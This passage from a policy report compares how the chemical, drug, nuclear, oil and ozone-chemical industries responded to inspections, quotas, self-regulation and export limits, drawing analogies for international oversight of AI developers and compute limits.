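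Companies probably stood to lose more from the trade restrictions than from inspections. If all 140 companies were inspected in the same year and each spent $300,000, the high end of Sterling's estimate, the total would be $42 million. If they made a 10 per cent profit on the threatened exports, they stood to lose $60 million. This comparison leaves out the ongoing cost of reporting and the theft of secrets, which nobody could price. The CMA first backed a ban in 1978, long before governments had agreed on the trade restrictions, so the restrictions can't explain its initial support. But they gave companies with doubts a reason to keep supporting the treaty when Congress was deciding on it.

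The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. One of the Senate's conditions barred sending any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis.

### The record since 1997

The United States then missed the deadline for declaring its chemical plants by about three years. Members had 30 days after joining to submit their first declarations, but Congress didn't pass the law requiring American companies to report until October 1998. The Commerce Department issued its rules at the end of 1999, and the government filed the industry declarations in 2000. Until then, OPCW inspectors visited commercial plants in Europe and Japan but not in the United States. Congress and federal agencies caused the delay, so it is poor evidence about companies' willingness to accept inspection. It does show that an industry can help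 write an international rule and still be free of it for years because its government hasn't made it national law.

Other governments have been slower. By 2012, fewer than half of the treaty's members had shown that they had all the key national measures in place (Daoudi, Hart and colleagues, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2012). A company in one of the remaining countries might have no legal duty to report what it makes.

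Industry inspections have become routine. The OPCW carried out 200 of them in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 facilities, 10 Schedule 3 facilities and 130 plants making other organic chemicals. The organisation planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned that rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries could keep it from completing the 2026 plan. He did not mention resistance from companies among the problems.

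The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), which represents about 80 per cent of world chemical production, gave a favourable account of the industry's behaviour in a paper for a 2008 conference on the treaty. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* says that companies in developed countries have respected the controls on trade and production, and presents support for the treaty as an extension of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety programme. It also says that no major problems had arisen with how the inspectorate handled business secrets. This last point is more persuasive than the rest, because the industry had worried so much about espionage that it would have had strong reason to complain.

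When the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection, it said the four sites it had visited that day were complying with the treaty, according to Diplomat Magazine. But inspectors see only a small part of the industry. In 2008, there were about 5,000 plants in the "other organic chemicals" group, and 10 to 15 per cent of them had flexible equipment that their owners could easily convert to make weapons agents, according to an analysis in the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). If the number of plants has stayed the same, 130 inspections a year would reach the average plant once every 38 years.

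In the deterrence condition set out earlier, the chance of detection at such a plant would then be at most 2.6 per cent a year, even if inspectors missed nothing. To deter a one-year breach, the penalty and the value of continued cooperation would together have to be worth 38 times the gain from it. Most chemical companies probably comply because they don't want to make weapons, so low odds of detection do little harm, but they could do serious harm with a rule that companies wanted to break.

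Governments have also obstructed better coverage. Some developing countries opposed moving inspections towards the flexible plants because many of the new ones were on their territory. ICCA, by contrast, asked the OPCW to choose sites according to risk, but it resisted making each visit more thorough. In its view, routine inspections exist to build confidence, and a country that suspects a violation should request a challenge inspection.

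Sampling caused a similar disagreement. Inspectors who can analyse a sample don't have to rely on a company's records, but the sample may also reveal how the company makes its product. ICCA accepted sampling in principle but wanted flexible procedures that would protect business secrets. It objected that nobody had settled the rules on safety, waste or what would count as a failed test, and it did not consider these questions urgent. Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist who had worked on the Office of Technology Assessment's study, wanted inspectors to use sampling more. The Senate's ban on foreign analysis also prevents the OPCW's laboratories abroad from checking a doubtful result from an American plant.

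ICCA's division of labour would make sense if countries used challenge inspections, but none had requested one by April 2008, even though the United States suspected several members of cheating. No challenge inspection is publicly known to have taken place since. Donald Mahley, a senior US official, told the Arms Control Association that Washington feared the political consequences if inspectors found nothing. The industry accepted a strong form of inspection that it has apparently never had to undergo, and has cited it as a reason to keep routine visits mild.

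The OPCW and the chemical industry now work closely together. Trapp notes that companies have opened their plants to train inspectors, and ICCA says the two sides have a joint steering committee. Some of this cooperation is unavoidable because inspectors need to understand modern plants, but it makes judgements from outside the partnership more valuable.

### Why drug makers opposed biological inspections

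Governments banned biological weapons in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but gave it no inspectors. In 1994 the treaty's members decided to negotiate an additional agreement, or protocol, to check compliance. By March 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages.

Under the draft, governments would have declared their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have sent small teams on short visits to declared sites chosen at random. It could also have asked a government to clear up a confusing declaration, or investigated a suspected violation. On a random visit, the host would have decided how much the team could see.

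The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the large drug companies, objected to random visits. It had supported ratification of the chemical treaty in 1997, but it thought that biological inspections posed a different threat to its members. A chemical sample may help a rival work out how a drug is made, but a few living cells can give the rival the means to make it. A company might spend years breeding a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and anyone who carried away a few cells on a swab could grow more.

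Drug makers also feared for their reputations. The fermentation tanks that produce vaccines or antibiotics could in principle produce a weapon, so an inspector could find suspicious equipment at almost any innocent plant. In 1994 Russian officials visited several Pfizer sites in the United States under a separate agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the industry remembered the visits as a warning. Companies also said that government drug regulators already inspected them.

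Drug companies would accept an investigation of a specific suspicion only if a majority of the new organisation's governing council first voted for it. This was much stricter than the chemical treaty's rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Drug companies also had a smaller part in drafting than the chemical industry did. They lobbied governments and briefed negotiators, but did not undertake anything comparable to the chemical industry's long programme of trial inspections.

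In July 2001 Mahley, then the US negotiator, said the United States couldn't support the draft and that no rewording would fix it. He argued that it would do little to catch or deter cheats, would put national security and business secrets at risk, and could weaken export controls. At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks collapsed. Governments have not agreed on an inspectorate since.

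The drug industry's opposition probably does not fully explain the protocol's failure. PhRMA's objections did match part of Mahley's explanation, and earlier lobbying had probably helped weaken the rules on visits, but the final draft gave companies considerable protection. Britain and other governments had run practice visits at biological plants and reported that hosts could keep their secrets. European drug companies had the same kind of secrets and shared many of PhRMA's worries, yet most European governments supported the draft. If random visits had been the only obstacle, the United States could have asked the other countries to remove them.

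Doubts about whether inspections would work had more substance. A government can grow a dangerous microbe in a small room that it is unlikely to declare, and clean up quickly afterwards. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006) describes biological weapons as easier to hide within civilian programmes than nuclear or chemical ones, but also calls the lack of effective verification for the biological treaty a serious loophole. These views are compatible, because an inspection system that misses many violations may still be better than none. The American doubts would have been more convincing if Washington had proposed a stronger system in place of the weak one.

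Government policy seems to have mattered at least as much as trade secrets in the protocol's rejection. The Bush administration distrusted several of the arms-control agreements it had inherited, and in December 2001 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. The protocol would also have required the government to declare its biodefence work, some of which was secret. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running classified biodefence projects, including one in which they built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. The industry's opposition made it easier to reject the protocol, but the administration would quite possibly have rejected it anyway.

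### How nuclear companies won limits on inspectors

The nuclear industry had much more business at stake. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while countries that already had them were exempt from inspection. The United States volunteered some civilian plants, as the Office of Technology Assessment notes, but companies in West Germany and Japan still feared bearing costs that their American competitors could avoid. They were building up their own reactor and fuel industries, and inspectors from rival countries might see their designs.

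Nuclear companies had no seat at the IAEA and worked through their governments. The main technical idea came from West Germany's nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, where a group led by the physicist Wolf Häfele proposed that inspectors follow the flow of uranium and plutonium with instruments at a few fixed points instead of moving freely around the plant. West Germany got this principle into the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An IAEA committee then included it in the model agreement it negotiated in 1970 and 1971, which was published in final form in 1972 and is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

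The IAEA's founding statute had provided for inspectors to have access at all times to all places. Under INFCIRC/153, routine inspections covered only declared nuclear material, and inspectors could normally go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant. The agreement also told the IAEA to avoid hampering the industry and to protect commercial secrets. It even put a ceiling on inspection time. For a plant that handled plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the basic formula was

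maximum inspection days per year = 30 × √E

where E is the amount of nuclear material in the plant, or passing through it each year, in units called effective kilograms. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one unit, and an inspection day is one inspector's visit of up to eight hours. A plant handling 2,500 kilograms of plutonium a year could therefore receive at most 1,500 inspection days. With four times as much plutonium, the maximum would only double, to 3,000 days. Larger plants got less inspection for each kilogram, and the formula gave companies a firm limit on the disruption they could expect. For smaller plants of this type, a minimum allowance of 450 days replaced the formula's result.

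With these assurances, both countries ratified the treaty, West Germany in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Japan did so after securing treatment comparable to that of Western Europe, which had its own regional inspectorate. Companies in both countries have undergone regular inspections ever since, and the inspections did not stop either country from building a large nuclear industry.

The weakness of the arrangement became clear in Iraq. IAEA inspectors had regularly checked the declared fuel at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret weapons programme, which included equipment for enriching uranium with giant magnets. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. European companies, including German ones, had supplied some of the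 programme's technology.

The limits that industrial countries had negotiated were only part of the problem. INFCIRC/153 allowed the IAEA to request a special inspection when the information it had was inadequate, but before 1991 the agency had never used this power to look for a secret site. It had little information about where to look, and its member governments had not encouraged it to search. Inspectors would not have found the magnets in Iraq by moving freely around German and Japanese reactors. But the industrial countries had wanted the same rules for everyone, so limits that protected the secrets of honest companies also suited a government hiding a bomb programme.

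In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol that widened inspectors' access. Countries that adopt it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of important equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of undeclared work. A country may still arrange managed access to protect companies' commercially sensitive information.

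The Additional Protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, including Germany and Japan, but some with important nuclear industries have not. Brazil has refused to sign it, and in 2004 it screened the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors, saying it needed to protect its technology. The agency eventually accepted a compromise. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether such a claim is sincere or an attempt to hide something.

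### Why the outcomes differed

| Point of comparison | Chemical industry | Drug and biotechnology industry | Civil nuclear industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments limited | Chemical weapons, and stocks of Schedule 1 chemicals | Biological weapons, already illegal since the 1970s | Use of nuclear material for weapons |
| Industry's role | Helped draft and test the procedures | Lobbied, with a smaller part in drafting | Worked through national governments |
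| What it accepted | Reports, routine visits and challenge inspections | Investigations of specific suspicions, after a majority vote | Regular checks on declared material |
| What it resisted | More searching routine visits, and sampling without strong secrecy rules | Random visits | Free movement around plants and unlimited inspection time |
| What followed | About 200 inspections a year, and no known challenge inspection | US rejection in 2001 and no inspectorate | A secret programme in Iraq, then wider but voluntary access |

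Giving up products it scarcely sold can't fully explain the chemical industry's cooperation, because American drug companies didn't sell biological weapons either, and they responded differently. The two industries worked under the same government in the same decade, and some companies were involved in both.

The three cases also differed in several other ways, and three are too few to separate the effects of those differences. Drug makers had secrets that an inspector could carry away in a sample of living material. Chemical makers had spent years helping to design the inspection procedures and had tested them in their own plants. They also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed outside the treaty, while the draft biological protocol carried no comparable trade penalty. And the US government wanted the chemical treaty in 1997 but not the biological protocol in 2001.

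Helping to draft the treaty probably did not create the chemical industry's support for it. The CMA endorsed a ban in 1978, eight years before the worldwide industry began to take an active part in the negotiations, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies that already favoured a treaty may have been more willing to work on it. Their involvement probably did more to produce procedures they could accept, and to keep their support when smaller companies attacked the treaty in 1997.

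The nuclear industry is a closer comparison to AI developers, since the inspected companies depended on the material that inspectors were counting. They accepted regular checks once their governments had secured limits on the inspectors. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't restrict how many reactors they could build or how much electricity their customers could generate. Inspection didn't come with a cap on an ordinary commercial product in any of the three industries.

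On the five-step scale of acceptance, these industries therefore provide evidence about the last step, inspection, but not about the fourth, obeying a very costly limit, which they have not faced. An AI developer might well admit inspectors if it could protect its secrets, although a thief who copied a trained model would have the whole thing, as with a drug maker's microbe. Chemical companies could sell the same solvents after an inspection as before, whereas a developer that kept to a strict ceiling on compute might have to cancel its next model.

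## How well have producers kept to limits they set for themselves?

Oil exporters have agreed to sell less oil, and chemical companies have given up products that customers still wanted. Unlike arms-control inspections, these limits cut into ordinary sales. The oil exporters exceeded their quotas almost all the time for nearly three decades. Makers of ozone-destroying chemicals mostly met their deadlines, though someone later secretly produced large amounts of a banned one. The American chemical and nuclear industries also wrote their own safety rules after disasters. Chemical companies that joined their industry's programme did no better than those that stayed out, but nuclear operators, whose rules were backed by a government regulator, appear to have become much safer.

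### Oil quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960, is a group of governments, most of which own the companies that pump their oil. The ministers who agree on a limit also control the producers that must keep to it, so producers have about as much say in OPEC as they could have in any international body. Decisions need consensus, which gives every member a veto. In 1982 ministers began to set formal quotas, which limit how many barrels a day each country may produce.

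A quota puts a small producer in a prisoner's dilemma, because its extra oil barely lowers the price of what it already sells. Suppose oil sells at $80 a barrel and an extra 200,000 barrels a day would lower the price by $1.60. A country that already sells 1 million barrels a day would earn about $15.7 million a day from the extra oil and lose $1.6 million on the rest. Saudi Arabia, if it were selling 10 million barrels a day, would earn the same $15.7 million but lose $16 million. Saudi Arabia would therefore have a reason to hold back whatever the others did, while the small producer would have almost none.

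In a 2014 study, the political scientist Jeff Colgan compared OPEC members' monthly output with their quotas from 1982 to 2009. As a group, they exceeded their quotas 96 per cent of the time. The nine main members went over by an average of 10 per cent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009. When a country stayed within its quota, the reason was often a strike or an accident.

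Frequent cheating doesn't prove that the quotas had no effect, because ministers may expect some cheating and set quotas lower to allow for it. Michael Levi, an energy specialist, made this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *OPEC paper tiger new study says yes*, and Colgan accepted it. If ministers wanted 30 million barrels a day and expected every member to exceed its quota by 10 per cent, they could set quotas totalling about 27.3 million. Even then, members' output should fall when their quotas fall. Colgan found that changes in quotas explained at most 1.8 per cent of the month-to-month changes in the nine main members' output, and Levi thought this test more persuasive than the evidence of cheating.

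Colgan also asked whether OPEC members produced less than similar countries outside the group. Using about thirty years of data on 42 oil-producing countries, he compared the share of proven reserves that each country extracted per year. OPEC members did extract their oil more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for factors such as investment risk and reserves per person. A country with a lot of oil and few people has less need to extract it quickly. He found weak evidence that Saudi Arabia held back more than its circumstances would predict, which is consistent with the example above.

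The Watson Institute's *OPEC at 60* (2020) quoted Colgan as saying that OPEC set easy targets and still often missed them. In an earlier response, published in Levi's *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan had stood by his claim that there was no good evidence of OPEC acting as a cartel. The Cato Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, also described OPEC as more of a political club than an effective cartel.

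Producers can benefit from belonging to such a group even if nobody keeps to the limits. Colgan estimated that OPEC membership was associated with diplomatic representation from nine more countries than a comparable oil producer outside the group would have. AI companies might also value a seat in an international body for the standing it gave them, so their willingness to join would be weak evidence that they would obey it.

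OPEC members have exceeded their quotas even though anyone who follows the oil market usually knows who is cheating. OPEC judges members' output partly by estimates from outside sources, but it has no good way to punish cheating. It has no fines, and its most powerful member, Saudi Arabia, can retaliate only by flooding the market. Saudi Arabia did this in late 1985, after cutting its own output for years while others cheated, and the price of oil fell by more than half within months. The low price hurt the countries that had kept to their quotas as well as those that hadn't.

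In the 1980s, while OPEC was discussing whether to base quotas partly on reserves, several members sharply raised the reserves they claimed to have. The reported total rose by roughly 300 billion barrels, far more than was discovered in that period. Some of the old figures were probably too low, but outsiders have long suspected that countries raised them to get bigger quotas.

OPEC's record since Colgan's data ends is more mixed. In April 2020, OPEC, Russia and several other producers agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, nearly a tenth of world supply, and they made most of the cut within two months. But the pandemic had reduced demand so much that storage tanks were filling up, and many producers would have had to pump less anyway. In 2024, after demand had recovered, Iraq and Kazakhstan repeatedly exceeded their quotas and promised to make up for it with later cuts. Kazakhstan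 then produced well above its quota again in 2025.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments required companies to stop making products that the companies had profited from for decades. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve CFC use by the end of the century. They tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992, when they brought a complete ban in developed countries forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

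Only governments vote on these limits, but industry specialists sit on the expert panels that advise them. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees judge whether a safer alternative exists for each use and whether companies could afford it. Helen Walter-Terrinoni, a member of the panel in 2024, had worked for the trade association of American air-conditioning and refrigeration manufacturers. Members have to disclose their interests. Marta Pizano, who co-chairs the committee on the pesticide methyl bromide, states in the Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* that she is a consultant who often works for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects. The committees have considerable influence because governments have agreed that all governments should try to respect the experts' findings, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

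Methyl bromide shows how this system treats an industry that isn't ready to stop. Farmers used the gas to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The treaty banned most uses from 2005 in developed countries and from 2015 in developing ones, but a government could ask for a "critical-use" exemption by showing that losing methyl bromide would seriously disrupt a market and that growers had no workable, affordable alternative. The expert committee then recommended an amount, and a meeting of governments decided. The figures below come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

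| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | about 16,050 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 | 81% |
| 2020 | 111 | 82.9 | 75% |
| 2024 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 100% |

The requests for 2005 came in more than 140 nominations. The only nomination for 2025 was from Canada, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Governments approved most of what applicants asked for in nearly every round, but the amounts still fell almost to zero.

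The exemptions were generous at first. The United States got one for 2005 of about 37 per cent of its 1991 consumption, although the treaty had allowed it only 30 per cent in each of the two years before the ban. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that sued the US government over the exemptions, complained that the request did not distinguish critical users from others. According to PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, he said that all American users together had used 15 per cent less in 2003 than the supposedly critical ones would in 2005.

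Farmers may also have changed less than the later decline suggests. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns that some may have used up stocks from before the ban instead of switching to alternatives. It thinks about 1,000 tonnes of old stock may remain, but only countries seeking exemptions have to report their stocks.

The ban also never covered the methyl bromide that exporters and port authorities use to keep pests from spreading through trade. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* explains that the treaty has separate rules for this use. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), which was more than 2,000 times the critical-use exemption for that year. Stopping pests at borders is a good reason for an exception, but a country can comply fully with the treaty and still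 use a lot of methyl bromide.

The treaty's official compliance record relies on what governments report. In 2026 the Ozone Secretariat listed eight countries that had appeared to exceed their limits for 2024, five of which had since corrected their figures and come into compliance. Eritrea had first reported using hydrofluorocarbons, a newer group of gases that the treaty now restricts, equivalent to 169,266 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was 17 tonnes over its limit, and its corrected figure was four tonnes under. Eritrea may well have made an honest mistake, but a system that depends on such reports would have trouble catching deliberate misreporting.

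Scientists discovered the treaty's most serious known breach by measuring the air. According to official reports, CFC production had ended by 2010. The amount of CFC-11, one of these gases, in the air should then have fallen faster and faster, but the decline slowed after 2012. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had risen, probably because someone was making the gas again. A later study traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China.

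| Average yearly emissions of CFC-11 | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 tonnes | 7,200 tonnes |
| 2014–2017 | about 70,000 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
| 2019 | 52,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |

These estimates, from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), have wide margins of error, and the middle figure for the world also covers 2018. Companies' secret production of CFC-11 was probably much larger than the rise in emissions, because most of the gas seems to have gone into insulating foam, which releases it slowly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates this production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Developing countries had never reported producing as much as 50,000 tonnes in a year, even when it was legal.

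The sharp fall in 2019 probably resulted from tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) suggests that action by Chinese industry may have helped too. However, Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, and nobody has identified the source of the other extra emissions. The breach went publicly unreported for about five years, and might have lasted much longer without air measurements. AI training doesn't leave a comparable trace in the atmosphere.

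### How much of the treaty's success was due to substitutes?

The companies that made CFCs could sell their customers substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer with about a quarter of the world's supply, announced its support for international limits in 1986 and said in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the substitutes, often at higher prices, and a worldwide ban would keep competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

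But good substitutes for many uses did not exist when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the prospect of a ban helped to create the alternatives that later made compliance cheap. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Electronics companies, which used a CFC to clean circuit boards, found after 1987 that they could clean many boards with water or change the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

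Strawberry growers had less to gain because they would be buying substitutes instead of selling them, and some cost more or worked less well. They kept asking for exemptions for years. The foam makers who used illegal CFC-11 were also buyers. Legal alternatives existed, but several manufacturers in China told undercover investigators in 2018 that the banned gas was cheaper and worked better. Substitutes probably explain much of the treaty's success, but having one available wasn't enough where it cost more and nobody was checking.

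### Responsible Care

The CMA, the American chemical industry's trade body, launched Responsible Care in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

Every CMA member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no required results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and in principle could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year, companies graded their own progress on a form that the chief executive signed. One CMA board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA could expel a company that persistently ignored the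 codes, but it did not expel any in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. American plants above a certain size must report their toxic chemical releases to the government, which gave the researchers a measure that the CMA didn't control. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

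Members were dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. A second analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant difference. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them better. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace, possibly because the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

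Companies that expected trouble in reducing pollution might have been the most eager to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised this objection and tried to correct for it in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They also distrusted some of the output data that King and Lenox had used, because a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. To estimate the effect of joining, they used facts about a company's other plants that would influence its decision to join but not the pollution from the plant in question. They still found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to its size, by 7 to 9 per cent.

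The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, said it had already changed the programme, and its spokesman pointed to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, members also had to get a certificate from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

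The auditors probably made little difference because they checked whether a company had a proper system for managing its environmental and safety work. A company with an excellent system can still release as much pollution as before. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit of its safety procedures and still train whatever model it liked.

### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every American company running a nuclear power plant joined it. They had strong reason to care about one another's plants, because another accident could turn the public against nuclear power, and federal law required all reactor operators to help pay for the damage from a serious accident at any one of them.

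About every two years, INPO sends a team of inspectors to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some are INPO employees and others work at rival companies' plants, so they can recognize a badly run control room. They watch operators and repair crews at work, interview staff and review records. INPO then gives the company a confidential report and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

The public doesn't see these ratings, but at a closed meeting each year, INPO's president has shown chief executives how every company's plants scored. An executive whose plants scored poorly has to face peers who could end up paying for his mistakes. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the electricity companies own together, also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums for insuring their plants against damage.

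Even so, pressure from other companies wasn't always enough. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company didn't fix the problems. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. In its recovery plan, Philadelphia Electric put much of the blame on the operators. INPO reviewed the plan and told the company in January 1988 that the real problem was its senior management. The company's president and chairman left soon afterwards, and the first reactor restarted in 1989. The regulator also imposed a $1.25 million fine, which was small compared with the cost of replacing two years of electricity.

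INPO didn't have the power to close Peach Bottom, but it could put more pressure on executives once the regulator had closed it. King and Lenox report that INPO had also twice shared its assessments of plants with the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored INPO therefore risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment.

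American reactors improved. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had fewer than two. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000. But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because the Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this lack of non-members as a general reason why programmes that sign up a whole industry are hard to evaluate.

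INPO's visits and the Commission's inspections could also miss the same problem, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water.

### Measurement, penalties and cost

| | Who checked | What a violator risked | What restraint cost |
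|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | Outside sources estimated output | Retaliation that also hurt obedient members | Lost oil sales, with nothing to replace them |
| Montreal Protocol | Governments reported on themselves, and scientists measured the air | Trade restrictions on countries and national penalties on companies | Often little for producers of CFCs, more for some users |
| Responsible Care | Companies graded themselves, with outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion in theory | Whatever the company chose to spend |
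| INPO | Experts from INPO and other companies | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and possible closure by the regulator | Spending on safety, partly recovered through better output |

OPEC's members cheated even though they could see one another doing it, so good measurement alone won't make producers keep to a limit. Measurement did help in China, because a government with the power to close factories acted on the results. Responsible Care was weak on both measurement and enforcement. Federal data showed how much each plant polluted, but the CMA didn't use them to punish anyone.

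It is harder to tell how much the penalties mattered, because the groups differed so much in how much members had to give up. OPEC asked its members to give up the most and had the worst record. INPO could enforce its standards better, but meeting them also often paid for itself, since a well-run reactor breaks down less and sells more electricity. Most electricity companies also had local monopolies, so they could teach one another how to run a plant without losing customers to each other. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and a limit on their models would be closer to an oil quota than to a safety inspection.

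AI companies may also find it harder to replace what they give up. A refrigerator maker could switch to a chemical that cooled just as well and did less harm to the ozone layer. An AI developer could keep to a compute limit by learning to build an equally capable model with less compute, but that model might be just as dangerous. Under a capability limit, the forbidden ability may be the one its customers want to buy.

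## How have computer and chip makers responded to export limits on computing power?

During the Cold War, Western governments stopped companies from selling advanced machines to the Soviet bloc. The United States later limited the speed of the computers that companies could sell to China and Russia, and since 2022 it has limited sales of AI chips to China. Some companies redesigned their products to comply with these limits, some pressed governments to raise them, and some violated them.

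Export limits differ from a ceiling set by a body that companies help govern. Most were American rules that allies only partly followed, and companies had no vote on them. They also restricted whom a company could sell to, not how much computing power it could use itself. But they provide the longest record of how companies behave when governments set numerical limits on computing power.

### How governments agree on export limits

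Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep useful technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Members agreed on a list of restricted goods, and any member could block a sale that another wanted to allow. CoCom couldn't give orders to companies, so each government had to restrict its own exporters under national law.

In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) could not block exports on CoCom's grounds, because the export law allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. MITI kept blocking them anyway, and exporters rarely questioned its decisions, according to The NOMOS Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed Japan's system around 1990. Japanese companies therefore went along for 18 years with restrictions that a court had found unlawful, though few of them depended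 on Soviet customers.

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members, which numbered 33 by 2002 and include Russia, agree by consensus on a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, point out that Wassenaar members, unlike CoCom members, can't overturn one another's licensing decisions. One country may sell a product after another has refused to.

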